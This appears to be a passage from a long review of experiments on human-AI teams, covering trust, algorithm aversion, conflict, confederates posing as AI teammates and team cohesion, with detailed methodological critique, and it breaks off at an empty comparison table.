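Other research has also found that people rate AI's ability above its benevolence. Matthews and colleagues cite such findings from several domains. They also describe a study in which delivery drivers saw AI managers as less benevolent than human managers, which lowered the drivers' trust even after accounting for ability and integrity. *Out of sync* (2026), a study of 17 student teams that each worked with an AI agent for five weeks, cites recent evidence that people commonly see AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth.

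People may have rated humans and AI most differently on benevolence. If overall trustworthiness is a simple average of ability, integrity and benevolence, the loss on benevolence could cancel the gains on the other two only if it was about as large as both combined. This is a guess, because Dennis and colleagues may have measured trustworthiness in some other way.

A low benevolence rating may matter little when teammates want the same thing. Matthews and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation between people, in which trust predicted cooperation more strongly when self-interest and the group's interest diverged. They suggest that perceived benevolence matters most in these situations, although nobody has yet tested this with AI teammates. They also mention a study in which people found a chatbot more benevolent when it wrote in a warm, humanlike style than in a technical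 one. A company could therefore use human cues to make AI teammates seem more benevolent, the one component of trustworthiness on which they lag, even if those cues don't improve the work.

Not all studies find that people trust AI and human members equally. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, found lower trust between members in human-AI teams of two than in all-human teams of two, and traced it to lower perceived trustworthiness. Teams of one person and one AI may be a special case. In the University of Arizona's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Team?*, Sachdeva, a co-author of the 2023 experiment, describes a later experiment that compared all-human teams with different mixes of people and AI agents. The teams produced retail advertisements from text, an image and a slide design. When AI agents outnumbered people, participants were less satisfied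 with both the process and the result, although the outcomes were the same. Participants were also less satisfied when one person was paired with one AI, but not when a single AI agent worked with a majority of humans.

This later experiment may qualify the finding that process satisfaction falls when an AI joins. It also found that participants were more likely to see a "faultline", a split between a human side and an AI side, when people and AI agents were equal in number. A faultline is milder than conflict, since members can notice one without having argued with anyone.

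### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is better than the human alternative. It implies that the same poor performance costs an algorithm more than it costs a person. For ratings such as trustworthiness, this means:

(strong AI − weak AI) > (strong human − weak human)

If the drop in ratings from good to poor work differs between AI and human teammates, a statistical test should find an interaction between the type of member and performance. Dennis and colleagues found this interaction only for conflict. They conclude that people judged the AI much as they judged humans, and that there was no evidence of algorithm aversion.

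Conflict is an exception to this conclusion. Poor work increased conflict more when the teammate was an AI, because teams had less conflict with a strong AI than with a strong human. They did not have more conflict with a weak AI than with a weak human, which is perhaps why the researchers do not count the result as aversion. For a team that has worked happily with a reliable agent, though, the size of the increase may matter more than how the agent compares with a hypothetical human colleague.

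The null result on the other outcomes has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that people treat a bad AI teammate like a bad human one. The sample may also have been too small, since interactions are much harder to detect than overall differences, as in the puzzle experiment. The design may have given aversion little chance to appear. Aversion usually starts when people rely on an algorithm and then see it fail, whereas Dennis and colleagues compared strong members with weak ones. Participants' willingness to work with a member is also a stated intention, and they may not have had to choose between the AI and an alternative.

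People may also fail to blame the AI for its mistakes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary of research on engineering design and decision-making, reports that people often attribute an AI's poor performance to themselves, lose self-confidence and keep following bad advice. *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, also from Carnegie Mellon, reports that designers often misjudge the AI's ability or their own, and so rely on it when they shouldn't. People who think an error was their own fault have no reason to abandon the AI or quarrel with it.

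### One AI presented as a human or as an AI

Dennis and colleagues' human and AI members may have differed in more than their identity. In Zhang, Chong and colleagues' *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (2023), by contrast, every participant worked with an AI, but the researchers told some of them that it was another human. They also varied whether the AI performed well or badly, which gives four conditions. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, describes two experiments, one on chess puzzles and one on designing a truss, the framework of bars that supports a bridge.

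In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted their teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI, even though the researchers had named distrust as an obstacle to cooperation. This finding is based on what participants did rather than what they said. The AI's performance significantly affected how well the person and the AI did together, but the identity label had no significant effect. Although more studies have examined the label alone, this experiment also varied the quality of the AI's work.

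People accepted more of the AI's decisions without doing better or worse on average, but that average could hide opposite effects with strong and weak teammates. Suppose that a person chooses correctly 60% of the time, a strong AI 80% and a weak AI 40%, and that the label "AI" makes people accept ten more decisions in every hundred, regardless of who is right. Those ten decisions would add two correct answers with the strong AI (10 × 0.20) and remove two with the weak one, so the average would not change. Such an effect would appear as an interaction between label and performance, and the abstract does not mention one.

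Both experiments fit the view that an AI label does not make people reject a teammate, but their results conflict on weak teammates. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated the low-performing "human" as more competent and helpful than the low-performing AI, although both were the same program, which looks like algorithm aversion. Dennis and colleagues' participants rated AI members' ability higher overall, and the gap did not depend on performance, which implies that they also rated the weak AI above the weak human.

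The task may explain this. Most people know that computers play excellent chess, so a weak chess program may seem broken while a weak human player seems ordinary. An AI that coordinates a team has no such reputation. Another possibility is that people are more polite about a teammate they believe to be a person. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants felt more time pressure with the "human" teammate, perhaps because they thought somebody was waiting for them. This would help explain why an equally good human causes more friction than an AI, though feeling rushed is quite different from perceiving conflict.

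### Recent experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the eight-condition experiment with a language-model agent. Matthews and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that evidence on humanlike conflict with AI was still limited. Two recent experiments study closely related questions, but neither measures conflict directly.

*The New Social Image* (2026) varied how competent and proactive a workplace AI was, and measured positive and negative feelings. Participants answered either as a team's leader or as one of the leader's colleagues. The reported degrees of freedom suggest a sample of about fifty. Leaders felt more positive when the AI was more competent (t(48) = 4.39, p < 0.001), while colleagues felt less positive and more negative. In general, people felt better when the AI was less proactive, and this difference was larger when the AI was competent.

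Dennis and colleagues' strong AI had a calming effect, at least compared with a strong human, but these results suggest that the effect may depend on who benefits. A competent assistant may make a leader look good and leave everyone else feeling redundant. An agent that often speaks up without being asked may also irritate people because its suggestions are too good to ignore. The experiment did not test a human in the AI's role, so people might feel the same about a competent and pushy colleague.

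Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, tested whether misunderstandings do more damage with an AI partner. They had 126 people plan and write a popular astronomy column with either the language model DeepSeek or a trained person posing as another participant. The partner left out key information once and said something ambiguous once, such as "You should know what I mean". Overall, trust in the partner and the quality of the columns did not differ significantly between human-AI and all-human teams. Chen and Zhang report that ambiguity reduced trust in the AI slightly more than trust in the human (d = 0.10, half the usual threshold for a small effect).

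Even this small effect is doubtful. Every participant experienced both kinds of misunderstanding but filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end, so the trust scores cannot show which kind lowered trust. Chen and Zhang also attribute the loss of trust to the AI's omissions in their abstract, but to ambiguous remarks in their analysis. They used a language model but describe its replies as partly scripted in one place and fully scripted in another, so the partner may have been closer to the scripted programs of the 1990s than to a current agent.

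### Reported conflict and actual disagreement

Perceived conflict is what people report on a questionnaire, which may not match how much they disagreed. People can disagree over a design and report little conflict because the discussion went well, or report a lot after a meeting in which nobody raised their voice. Dennis and colleagues also refer only to "conflict" in their abstract, so it is unclear whether a strong AI reduced task, relationship or process conflict, each of which would call for a different response from a company.

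In an experiment by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), each participant designed a truss with two AI teammates, and all three had equal votes on every step. The researchers arranged for the AI teammates sometimes to agree with the participant and sometimes to outvote them, and made the AI teammates either strong or frequently wrong. Participants who were outvoted showed no strong negative emotions if the decision turned out well, which fits Dennis and colleagues' finding that strong AI members cause little conflict.

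The condition about good outcomes is important because the abstract does not report how people felt when the AI teammates outvoted them and were wrong. But a single low-performing AI significantly reduced the team's performance. Participants' self-confidence did not consistently reflect whether the team's choice had been better or worse than their own, so they may not have noticed when the vote hurt them.

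People can also deal with a bad AI by ignoring it, which is harder to do with a bad colleague. Matthews and colleagues point out that operators of automated systems commonly resolve a conflict by neglecting the system and relying on their own judgment. A team that does this may report no more conflict than usual while getting nothing from its AI, and researchers cannot use a conflict questionnaire to tell it from a team that works well with its agent. The teams in the puzzle experiment that learned to ignore the Puzzle Master's false clues may have done the same. Teams cannot neglect an AI that has a vote or controls part of the work, and Matthews and colleagues expect task conflict in these cases to spread into relationship conflict.

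Matthews and colleagues also predict that the kind of conflict depends on how people see the AI. If they see it as an advanced tool, they will treat a bad recommendation as a technical fault and check the data. If they see it as humanlike, they may take the disagreement personally and look for a motive. A disaffected delivery driver, for example, might believe that an AI was prompting mistakes to give the company an excuse to fire people. If the theory is right, seeming humanlike is a risk for an error-prone agent, but Matthews and colleagues call it preliminary, and there is little evidence for the prediction about humanlike AI. They suggest testing the theory by having an AI give deliberately poor advice and asking people whether they blame a technical fault or bad intentions.

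## Teams told that a teammate is an AI

Matthews and colleagues' theory depends on what people believe their teammate is, and researchers can change that belief just by changing the teammate's label. Zhang and colleagues did this in pairs of one person and one AI. In a larger team, the label may also affect how the people treat each other.

It is difficult to keep a teammate's behavior the same whether it is labeled human or AI. In the two main experiments on teams of three, a person secretly played the AI, and the researchers compared these teams with all-human teams. In both, the person playing the AI differed from an ordinary participant in more than the label.

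### A pretend AI in an island game

Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, studied 75 undergraduates in 30 teams. Fifteen teams had three participants who knew they were all human. The other fifteen had two participants and a confederate (a person working for the researchers) whom the participants believed to be an AI.

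*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* (Musick, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) describes the computer game that the teams played. Three players escape from an island by collecting six objects in as few moves as possible. Each player starts in a different corner, and three of the objects lie on terrain that only one player can cross. The other three lie on open ground, each equally far from two players, so one of the two has to hold back or both waste moves. Players take turns and may skip a turn without penalty. They cannot talk or write, so they can signal a plan only by skipping a turn or by setting off clearly in one direction. Teams play five easy maps, then five medium ones, then five hard ones that need more coordination.

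Shi (2023), in *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics*, reproduces the results. Each score is a number of moves, so lower is better. The last three rows show averages on the researchers' measures of how the team thought together, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | All-human teams | Teams with a pretend AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves, all maps | 357.73 | 362.93 |
| Moves, easy maps | 106.27 | 110.90 |
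| Moves, medium maps | 118.84 | 124.43 |
| Moves, hard maps | 132.98 | 127.80 |
| Perceived team cognition (lower is better) | 7.02 (3.07) | 10.13 (4.77) |
| Similarity of mental models of the team | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) |
| Similarity of mental models of the task | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.52 (0.13) |

Participants who believed they had an AI teammate needed about 1.5% more moves overall. They did worse on the easy and medium maps but needed about 4% fewer moves on the hard ones. These differences are small in practice but statistically clear because teams varied so little.

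Schelble and colleagues compared teammates' mental models by asking participants whether pairs of concepts about the task and the team were related. They turned each person's answers into a network and scored how similar teammates' networks were, from 0 to 1. The AI label had no significant effect on similarity. But each group had fifteen teams, and for mental models of the team, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.12 lower with a pretend AI to 0.02 higher, so the label could still cause a sizable drop in similarity.

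Perceived team cognition is how well members think their team understands the work and coordinates. It was worse in teams with a pretend AI, and performance on the medium maps seems to account for most of that. Believing in an AI raised the number of moves on these maps by 1.3 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of moves worsened perceived team cognition by 0.46. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.60, and the direct effect of the label was a non-significant 0.14. About four fifths of the total of 0.74 therefore ran through performance. (Shi gives the total as 0.37, which appears to be the same effect on a scale that halves it.)

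On this account, people thought less of their team because it played worse, and the label itself had little direct effect on their opinion. But the researchers did not assign performance at random. Feeling poorly coordinated may instead have led teams to waste moves, which would produce much the same statistics.

Shi objects that the game was simple, that nobody could communicate, and that a hidden person cannot represent how a real AI learns and adapts. These are fair points about how far the results generalize. But Shi wrongly describes the extra moves on the medium maps as a slight advantage for teams with an "AI", and wrongly credits the better scores on the hard maps to the computational abilities of AI, although no AI took part.

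The comparison itself also has problems. According to Shi, the researchers averaged the human members' moves and left out the confederate's. The average would cover three players in an all-human team but only two in a team with a pretend AI. If the best routes on one map take 7, 7 and 10 moves, and the "AI" has the longest, the all-human team averages 8 and the other team 7, even when both play identically. If the third player's route was relatively short on the easier maps and long on the hard ones, this difference in averaging could reverse the gap by itself. Unless Schelble and colleagues corrected for it, the result on the hard maps is doubtful.

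The confederate was also a practiced player, while the third member of an all-human team was new to the game. Even when trying to play like a beginner, a practiced player may still help on maps where coordination matters most. The hard maps also always came last, so teams may have done better on them because they had got used to their "AI" over ten maps, rather than because the maps were hard.

### A hidden pilot in a spacecraft

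In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each saw a different part of the view. Random turbulence kept pushing the ship around, so the two steering members had to constantly correct its course. Each flight had fifteen rings, starting with five easy ones 2.5 times the width of the ship and ending with five hard ones 1.5 times its width.

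Ten all-human teams and twelve teams with a pretend AI called Alice each attended three sessions on different days. A video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI that could communicate in real time, but one experimenter, an expert at the task, played Alice for every team. Alice always controlled the speed, and a device altered the expert's voice.

The all-human teams passed more rings than the teams with Alice (F(1, 20) = 23.3, p = 0.0001), a gap of about two standard deviations. The difference was not significant in the first session (p = 0.11) but became clear in the second and third. After the first session, Alice's teammates rated Alice as less helpful and less of a leader than all-human teams rated their own speed pilot. By the third session the ratings were about equal, and trust in Alice had risen each time. Rising trust did not close the performance gap, which suggests that ratings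 of an AI teammate are not a reliable sign of how well the team works.

Qin and colleagues allowed no speech in some flights, only command words such as "up" or "slower" in others, and free speech in the rest. The same rules applied to Alice, who spoke more than either participant. Teams with Alice talked less overall, and the researchers suggest that this contributed to their lower scores. It cannot be the main reason, because the gap in scores was as clear when nobody could speak (F = 13.3) as with command words (F = 12.1) or free speech (F = 13.9).

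The two steering participants also pressed their controls far more often with Alice than with a human speed pilot. Their pupils were wider and they blinked more, which the researchers interpret as signs of higher arousal and of lower engagement or a heavier mental load. The researchers think the participants were overcompensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings.

Qin and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the AI's limits, including its "limited adaptability to human behavior" and its inability to develop a shared mental model with the others. But Alice was a person, with a person's ability to adapt, so an AI's limits cannot explain the scores. The gap may have come from what the label led participants to expect, or from how Alice flew, which reflected one expert's habits and equipment, and neither would show what a real AI can or cannot do.

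The expert's flying, and not only the AI label, may have affected the teams. Alice's operator used a keyboard and a flat monitor, while the human speed pilots wore headsets, and the researchers had trained the operator to behave consistently from one flight to the next. Someone flying to a fixed pattern may respond less to struggling teammates than a fellow beginner would. The expert may also have flown faster. Alice and the human speed pilots pressed their controls about equally often, but the researchers counted a long press as one action, so equal counts do not imply equal speed. A faster ship would be harder to steer, which could explain the extra presses, the arousal and the missed rings even if the label had no effect.

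The teams themselves may also have differed. The researchers ran the all-human teams in one phase and the teams with Alice in another, instead of assigning people to them at random. They then dropped 13 of 23 all-human teams, five because a member missed a session and eight because of equipment trouble, but only one of 13 teams with Alice. The all-human teams that remained may have been unusually committed. A third group of teams, flying with the same expert on the same keyboard but told that the expert was a person, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

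### Opposite results on hard tasks

Teams with a pretend AI scored better on the hard maps of the island game but worse on the hard rings of the spacecraft task. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Schelble and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Turns, with pauses to plan | Continuous steering |
| Talking | None | None, command words or free speech |
| Person behind the "AI" | Confederate imitating a typical player | Expert with a keyboard and monitor |
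| Score | Moves made by participants | Rings passed by the team |
| When the hard level came | Last five of fifteen maps | Last five rings of every flight |
| Hard level with a pretend AI | About 4% fewer moves (better) | Fewer rings (worse) |

Communication rules do not explain the contradiction, because the island players could not talk at all and the teams with Alice did worse even in silence. Pace may be a better explanation. If believing that a teammate is an AI makes people tense, it should do more harm to someone making constant small corrections than to someone with time to think about a route. But that would explain only why the AI label did less harm in the island game, not why it would help on the hard maps.

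The evidence that difficulty widened the gap in the spacecraft task is also weaker than Qin and colleagues suggest. The difference was not significant on the easy rings (p = 0.44) but was on the intermediate (p = 0.027) and hard rings (p = 0.049). The gaps were roughly 0.3, 1.0 and 0.9 standard deviations, so the gap did not grow between intermediate and hard. Qin and colleagues do not report testing whether the gap differed between levels. A flight ended at the first collision or missed ring, so a team that crashed on an intermediate ring also lost the points for the hard ones.

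The published figures also do not quite fit together. If teams that did well on one size of ring tended to do well on the others, the F value for the total could not exceed 10.7, the sum of the three separate F values. The reported value is 23.3, so at least one of the figures probably comes from a different calculation.

The contradiction probably comes more from the experiments' designs, particularly the island game's scoring and the spacecraft task's crash rule, than from how people behave under pressure. Neither experiment is good evidence on whether an AI label hurts more when the work is hard.

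### What players said about teammates they believed to be machines

Musick and colleagues interviewed 46 teams after they played the island game. Fifteen teams knew that they were all human, and in another fifteen, two participants believed that the third player was an AI. Schelble and colleagues report the same numbers for their experiment, and Schelble is an author of both papers, so the two probably describe largely the same teams. In the remaining sixteen teams, each participant believed that both teammates were AI agents, but the teammates were really two other participants who had been told the same thing. When the researchers asked afterwards, only four people doubted the story.

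Players in all-human teams described learning to predict one another. They skipped turns to offer a teammate an object, or set off early in one direction to claim one themselves. People who believed they were the only human mostly described reacting to whatever the others had just done, and one called a teammate "literally just the computer". Many of them complained that they could not communicate, although they had the same means of signaling as everyone else.

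Teams with two known humans and one "AI" were more like all-human teams. In 11 of the 15, at least one member said they treated the AI the same as their human teammate. Musick and colleagues think that having another person on the team prompted people to look for teamwork from everyone, including the AI. However, in two of these 11 teams (Teams 3 and 4), a member also described ignoring the AI or leaving it to do what it liked.

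Musick and colleagues argue that the label must explain the differences because every "agent" behaved like a typical human player. But in the sixteen teams where everyone believed that all their teammates were AI, the "agents" were people who thought signaling was pointless, so they probably signaled less. A participant who complained that the teammates never adapted may have been describing them accurately. The label could therefore have hurt these teams both by discouraging each player from cooperating and by leaving each with two uncooperative partners. The same could happen when people on a team with several AI agents stop trying to coordinate with anyone.

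Musick and colleagues did not set out to measure performance, so their conclusion that teams with two AI agents were "the least effective" rests on what players said in interviews that averaged less than seven minutes per team. The number of participants is also puzzling. They report 100, but the first thirty teams needed 75, which leaves 25 people for sixteen teams that should have had 48.

Two earlier experiments that Musick and colleagues describe did measure performance. Demir and colleagues (2018) told participants in a simulated drone crew that one member was an autonomous agent, though a person played the part. Those crews performed worse and planned ahead less than crews who knew that everyone was human. Walliser and colleagues (2017) also found worse performance with a supposed agent when they told participants that their own results would count separately, but not when they told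 them that their results depended on the agent's. This fits the 1996 desert experiment, where a shared evaluation made students feel like a team with a computer.

### One bot under two labels

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put participants recruited online in groups of three people and one bot. They introduced the bot as either a human or an AI but used the same program under both labels, which avoided the problem of the unusual hidden player. The analysis covers 236 people. The bot followed fixed rules and could not talk, unlike a current language-model agent.

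In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player got back 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, so each player earned the most by keeping everything. If everyone gave everything, though, each would end the round with 150. The bot always gave all its tokens, always gave none, or matched the group's previous average.

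Contributions under the two labels differed by 0.40 tokens, with a 90% interval from −3.75 to 2.95. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than five tokens, a limit they had not preregistered. Ratings of trust, fairness and group cohesion did not differ significantly either. The only significant difference was that people in groups with a labeled AI agreed less that they had adjusted their behavior to the group's expectations (p = 0.031).

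This is the best evidence so far that a label can make no difference to how a group gets along, but the trust and cohesion ratings deserve less confidence than the contributions. The researchers tested whether contributions were equivalent, but for trust and cohesion they report only that differences were not significant, so small differences remain possible. Even the interval for contributions is probably too narrow, because the main analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for the influence of the three group members on one another.

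Players also saw only the total in the pot, not who had given what. Mutzner and colleagues think that this hid the bot's behavior, so players had no behavior to connect with the label. That is surely part of the reason, but the total still gave players some information. Three people typically put in about 120 tokens in total in the early rounds, so a bot that gave everything almost doubled the pot compared with one that gave nothing. Yet people's own contributions hardly changed with the bot's strategy. When players barely respond to a free-rider, a label has little chance to affect what they do, and the result may not carry over to a team where everyone can see the AI's work.

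People's first reactions can also differ from what they report after playing. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people read about a new member joining a hypothetical team. They rated the newcomer as less trustworthy when it was an AI and reported less emotional trust in it. They based these ratings on the label and their general opinion of AI, without seeing how the newcomer behaved.

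### From a label to a visible machine

A company that adds an AI agent to a team changes both what the members believe and how their teammate behaves. The total effect has two parts:

(real AI, known to be AI) − (human, known to be human) = [(human, believed to be AI) − (human, known to be human)] + [(real AI, known to be AI) − (human, believed to be AI)]

The first bracket on the right is the effect of belief, which an experiment can measure by having a person secretly play the AI. The second is the effect of everything a real agent does differently from a person, such as answering instantly, making strange mistakes or speaking in a robotic voice. Suppose an all-human team scores 100, a team with a pretend AI scores 95 and a team with a real one scores 110. Belief lowers the score by five points and behavior raises it by fifteen, so the real AI improves the score by ten. An experiment with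 only a pretend AI would show just the five-point drop.

The effect of what people believe about a teammate may also depend on what the teammate really is. People may forgive a stupid mistake by a teammate labelled human but not by one labelled AI, as the chess puzzles suggested, or they may stop thinking about the label once the teammate proves useful. To find out, researchers have to test all four combinations of belief and reality in the same experiment. Mutzner and colleagues tested only the two combinations with a real machine, while Schelble and colleagues and Qin and colleagues tested only the two with a real person, which is one reason their results are hard to combine.

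Experiments in which a hidden person plays the AI are an especially poor guide to how teams respond to agents that are visibly machines. Participants in the island game were told before they started that their teammate was an AI, but it then played much like a person, which may be why so many of them came to treat it as "just like anyone else". A visibly mechanical agent keeps reminding people what it is. These experiments cannot show whether such reminders strengthen the effect of the label or whether people get used to it.

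The experiments also described the AI differently. Musick and colleagues told participants that it had learned to complete the task as efficiently as possible, and Qin and colleagues called Alice state-of-the-art. Both descriptions presented the teammate as capable, not just as an AI, so participants may have held it to a higher standard when it played like an ordinary person or flew stubbornly. The students who played the island game took part by early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so their expectations of an AI teammate may be out of date.

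## Cohesion and trust when an AI joins a team

The puzzle experiment used the frequency of people's pronouns as an indirect measure of closeness, and it had no all-human teams. A more direct test is to ask people in both human-AI and all-human teams how close they feel. Timing matters too, because companies often add an AI agent to a team whose members already know each other, while most experiments include it from the start.

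In *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, pairs of people worked together for 20 minutes, then for another 20 with a third member, either another person or an AI. The researchers measured cohesion, team identification and psychological safety, which are "emergent states", or feelings and beliefs that develop as members interact. They analyzed 67 teams and 134 people, so they counted two members per team and left out the newcomer. The tasks were creative brainstorming, according to *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* (2026), an article from RC Trust, the research center of co-author Greta Ontrup.

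The researchers used social identity theory to predict that cohesion, team identification and psychological safety would all be lower in human-AI teams. Cohesion and team identification were lower, but psychological safety did not differ significantly. People in human-AI teams also identified less with the AI than with their human teammate.

The abstract does not give the size of these differences, but the sample allows a rough estimate. If the researchers split the teams about evenly and compared team averages, a difference had to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant. If they compared the 134 people individually, about a third was enough. The gaps in cohesion and identification were therefore probably at least small to medium, although adjusting for first-round scores would have made smaller gaps detectable. The result on psychological safety is weaker evidence, because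 the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Lyons and colleagues' idea that a machine might make people feel safer has not been strictly tested.

It is also unclear whether the AI lowered cohesion. The human-AI teams contained two people and the all-human teams three, so the third person may have raised cohesion while the AI left it unchanged. RC Trust describes people as feeling less connected when an AI was involved, which suggests that the AI did lower cohesion. Comparing each team's ratings before and after the newcomer arrived would settle this, as would a control group of pairs that gained no new teammate. The reported comparison is the right one for a company choosing between hiring a person and adding an AI, but it may make the AI look worse than it is for a company that would otherwise add nobody.

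People also identified less with the AI than with their human teammate. But they had already worked with that teammate for 20 minutes when the AI arrived, and a human newcomer might have seemed like an outsider at first too. Comparing an AI newcomer with a human one would be fairer. RC Trust doesn't specify whether the newcomer it calls an "AI system" was a working program or a hidden person, so the results may reflect a real agent's behavior or only the AI label.

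### Did people feel less close because they thought the team did worse?

The researchers report that self-rated team performance and trust in the team mediated the lower cohesion and identification. In a mediation, a cause works through something in between. Here, the AI's arrival would make members think that the team was performing worse, or make them trust it less, and this would then make the team feel less close. For a single mediator, researchers divide the total effect into two parts:

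total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here, a is the effect of an AI newcomer on the performance rating, and b is how much cohesion changes with that rating among teams of the same type.

If the explanation is right, companies should be able to restore most of the lost cohesion by using an agent that does better work. But, as in the island game, the researchers did not assign performance at random, so b is only a correlation between two questionnaire measures. People may rate an agent's performance lower because they dislike sharing a team with software, which would reverse the direction of cause.

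A general impression of the session could also affect every answer. Suppose that an AI newcomer makes the session half a point less enjoyable, and that each one-point change in enjoyment changes people's ratings of both performance and cohesion by one point. Both ratings then fall by half a point, although neither influences the other. If enjoyment accounts for half the variation in performance ratings within each group, b will be 0.5. The analysis will then wrongly attribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, half the fall in cohesion, to the fall in performance ratings.

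To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to control performance, for example by giving some teams an AI with good ideas and others an AI with poor ones. Self-rated performance can also differ from actual performance, because people may believe their team did badly with an AI when it did as well as other teams.

### Students who played the AI

Georganta and Ulfert scored performance objectively, in two preregistered experiments with 247 two-person teams and 106 three-person teams. They recruited students from a German university and, for the larger teams, also from a Dutch one. (They give the total as 828 people, but the final samples add up to 812. The other 16 are apparently eight statistical outliers and their partners, whom they dropped from the analysis of pairs.)

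Each team worked for an imaginary smartphone company and designed a fitness app, once for students and once for people over 65. For each version, the members had 20 minutes to use text chat to discuss six features, such as how often the app should send reminders, and chose one of three options for each. One option was always correct, but only one member's briefing contained the information that identified it. Teams had to share what they knew, and they earned more money if they did it well.

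The AI was always the "software developer", and another participant played the part because chatbots at the time could not hold a natural conversation. In both human-AI and all-human teams, the developer was an ordinary participant who had taken the same tutorial on writing like a chatbot, with rules such as "Stick to the facts and avoid emotions". This avoids a weakness of the island and spacecraft experiments, in which a practiced player or an expert stood in for the AI.

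The match was still imperfect. The students playing the AI knew they were doing so and may have written more stiffly than developers who played themselves. The researchers dropped two of the larger teams because the "AI" had given a real name. The tutorial may also have made the human developers sound like machines, which would shrink any difference between the two types of team.

### Less trust in pairs

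Each developer was paired with a "designer," who rated the developer's trustworthiness and similarity after the first round of work and trust in the developer after the second. Designers rated an "AI" developer 0.19 points less trustworthy on a five-point scale (p = 0.03). Each additional point of trustworthiness was associated with 0.69 points more trust, so lower trustworthiness ratings accounted for a 0.13-point drop in trust (0.19 × 0.69), about half of the total drop of 0.25. The 95% interval for this indirect effect, −0.261 to −0.004, barely excludes zero.

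Similarity did not explain the loss of trust. People trusted partners more when they saw them as similar, but they did not rate the AI as significantly less similar (−0.09, p = 0.42). This result does not fit well with the social identity explanation, in which people distrust an AI because it is not one of them. But designers with an AI partner did identify less with the team, scoring 4.66 compared with 5.23 on a seven-point question, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The AI label may therefore have made the team feel less like a group without making the partner's views seem less similar to their own.

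This mediation analysis is better than one based on a single questionnaire because trust was measured after trustworthiness, and later trust cannot have caused the earlier ratings. A general impression from the first few minutes could still have shaped both measures.

The paper's correlation table also does not match its model. Later trust correlates 0.32 with trustworthiness and 0.27 with similarity. Together, these could account for only about a tenth of the variation in trust, but the model accounts for 64%. The table also shows almost no correlation between the AI label and trustworthiness (0.01), although the model's main finding is that the label lowers trustworthiness. Most likely, the table contains ratings from before the task under the wrong heading. If so, the model may be right, but these correlations can't be used to check it.

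The gap was largest for cognitive trust, which is confidence in a partner's competence and reliability. It averaged 3.95 with an AI and 4.25 with a human (p < 0.005). Affective trust, which is closeness and feeling able to share worries, hardly differed (3.40 with an AI and 3.51 with a human). *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, a scenario study by the same researchers, found that people had less affective trust in an imagined AI colleague than in a human one, but about the same cognitive trust, and were as willing to rely on it. People may therefore see an AI as competent but distant when they imagine working with it, and as less competent when they actually do, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

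The most surprising ratings came from the students who played the AI. They knew their partner was human, yet they rated that partner as less trustworthy than developers in all-human pairs rated theirs (3.90 against 4.10) and less similar (3.75 against 4.04), and trusted them less (3.57 against 3.85). All three differences were significant. These partners were not labeled as AI, so distrust of an AI label cannot explain the lower ratings.

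Designers may have written more curtly to a teammate they believed was a machine, and the students posing as the machine may have noticed. Pretending to be a program may also have made those students feel detached. In either case, the conversation probably differed between the two types of pair, so some of the designers' lower trust may be a reaction to a stiffer exchange that they had perhaps helped to create. This could also happen with a real agent, since a language model adjusts its replies to the way people write to it.

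### The same performance, and little difference in trios

The AI label did not affect how well teams used their information. Pairs scored 13.82 with an "AI" and 13.91 without one (p = 0.56), and trios scored 16.91 and 16.93 (p = 0.89). These comparisons are precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about 0.33 standard deviations in pairs and 0.4 in trios. Similar scores were expected, since the teammates under both labels were people with the same briefing, but they show that people can identify less with a team that performs just as well.

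In trios, a marketing expert joined the designer and the developer. The researchers expected the AI label to lower trust in individual members and, as a result, trust in the whole team, but they found no significant indirect effect (−0.04, interval −0.12 to 0.01). Average identification was 5.30 when a member was labeled "AI" and 5.28 otherwise. Trust in the developer's competence was also nearly identical.

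Georganta and Ulfert suggest that companies start by adding AI agents to teams with at least two people. This advice is plausible because people in a trio still have each other, whereas a person paired with an AI has no human teammate. The satisfaction ratings in the later experiment that the University of Arizona described follow the same pattern.

The evidence does not clearly show that a third member removes the problem. The gap in identification was 0.57 points in pairs and about zero in trios, but a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two differ. The difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 0.31 and a p value of about 0.06. Trios also reported less affective trust in the "AI" developer (3.21 against 3.44). That gap was not significant with only 106 teams (p = 0.097), but it is about a third of a standard deviation,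 as large as the significant gap in identification among pairs.

### Comparing the results on cohesion

The results from the trios seem to contradict those from the experiment in which a third member joined an existing pair. Both studies compared teams of two people and an AI with teams of three people, but only one found lower identification in the teams with an AI. The table below lists the differences between the studies and adds Mutzner and colleagues' online game, which also measured cohesion.

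| Experiment | Team with the AI | What played the AI | When it joined | Cohesion | Team identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
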